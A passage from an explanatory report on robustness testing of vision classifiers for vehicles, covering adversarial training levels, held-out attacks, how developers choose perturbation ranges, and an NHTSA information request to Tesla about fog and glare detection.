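| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training raised the score against every attack and tripled the score against unforeseen ones. From ε = 4 to ε = 16, the score against the attack used in training kept rising, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the network trained at ε = 16, even though the one trained at ε = 4 was better against unforeseen attacks and more accurate on ordinary images. The best average score against unforeseen attacks was 50.7, from a network trained on ℓ2 changes, which is still far below what specialised training reaches.

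Testing on held-out attacks thus helps to choose between defences, but it does not guarantee performance in the field. The six attacks are only some of those researchers have thought of, while an attacker will look for any that works. Testing on randomly sampled perturbations is especially misleading. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow barely affected classifiers, whereas a light snowfall with optimised flakes caused confident errors.

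If attacks are a serious risk, the developer should employ people who know the system to attack it, without limiting them to the listed perturbations, and repeat this whenever someone publishes a new kind of attack. Making a successful attack less useful also helps. For example, a van that checks speed limits against a map would be harder to fool with a sticker on a sign.

### Who chooses the ranges

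A developer who knows where the classifier fails can end the test range just before that point. If the van's classifier fails at brightness factors below 0.35, testing from 0.4 to 1.6 would show no failures, while testing from 0.3 to 1.6 would show some. Either range can look reasonable in a table, so the developer could leave out the failures without stating anything false.

Even perturbation ranges chosen in good faith can be hard to relate to real driving conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. An advantage of this method is that the classifier's weaknesses can't influence the range. But the range depends on what a few people could make out on a screen rather than on how thick the fog gets where the car drives.

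Testing over a narrow range of perturbation sizes can also make robustness seem to carry over when it doesn't. Kang and colleagues took a network trained against ℓ2 attacks and tested it on warped images. It seemed to resist small warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that its robustness did not extend to warping. They therefore test each attack over a wide range, from sizes where specially trained networks do almost as well as on unaltered images to sizes where those networks fall below 25% accuracy or people become confused.

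The choice of range matters less if the developer publishes the whole curve of error rate against perturbation strength, in physical units and well past the expected conditions. A reader who expects visibility of 80 m can then look up the error rate at 80 m. NHTSA similarly asks Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measures such as fog density where they are known. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for the warning function.

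The range of conditions tested should match what the developer promises. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, stating that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A developer that makes this claim has no grounds for ending a fog test at a convenient visibility.

Independent testers can set the perturbation ranges from their own measurements and keep the exact settings secret until the test. They should receive the complete system, including the camera and its software, because the developer's test images may leave out faults that arise before the image reaches the classifier. Developers usually have far more field data than testers, so testers also need access to that data, including data on failures.
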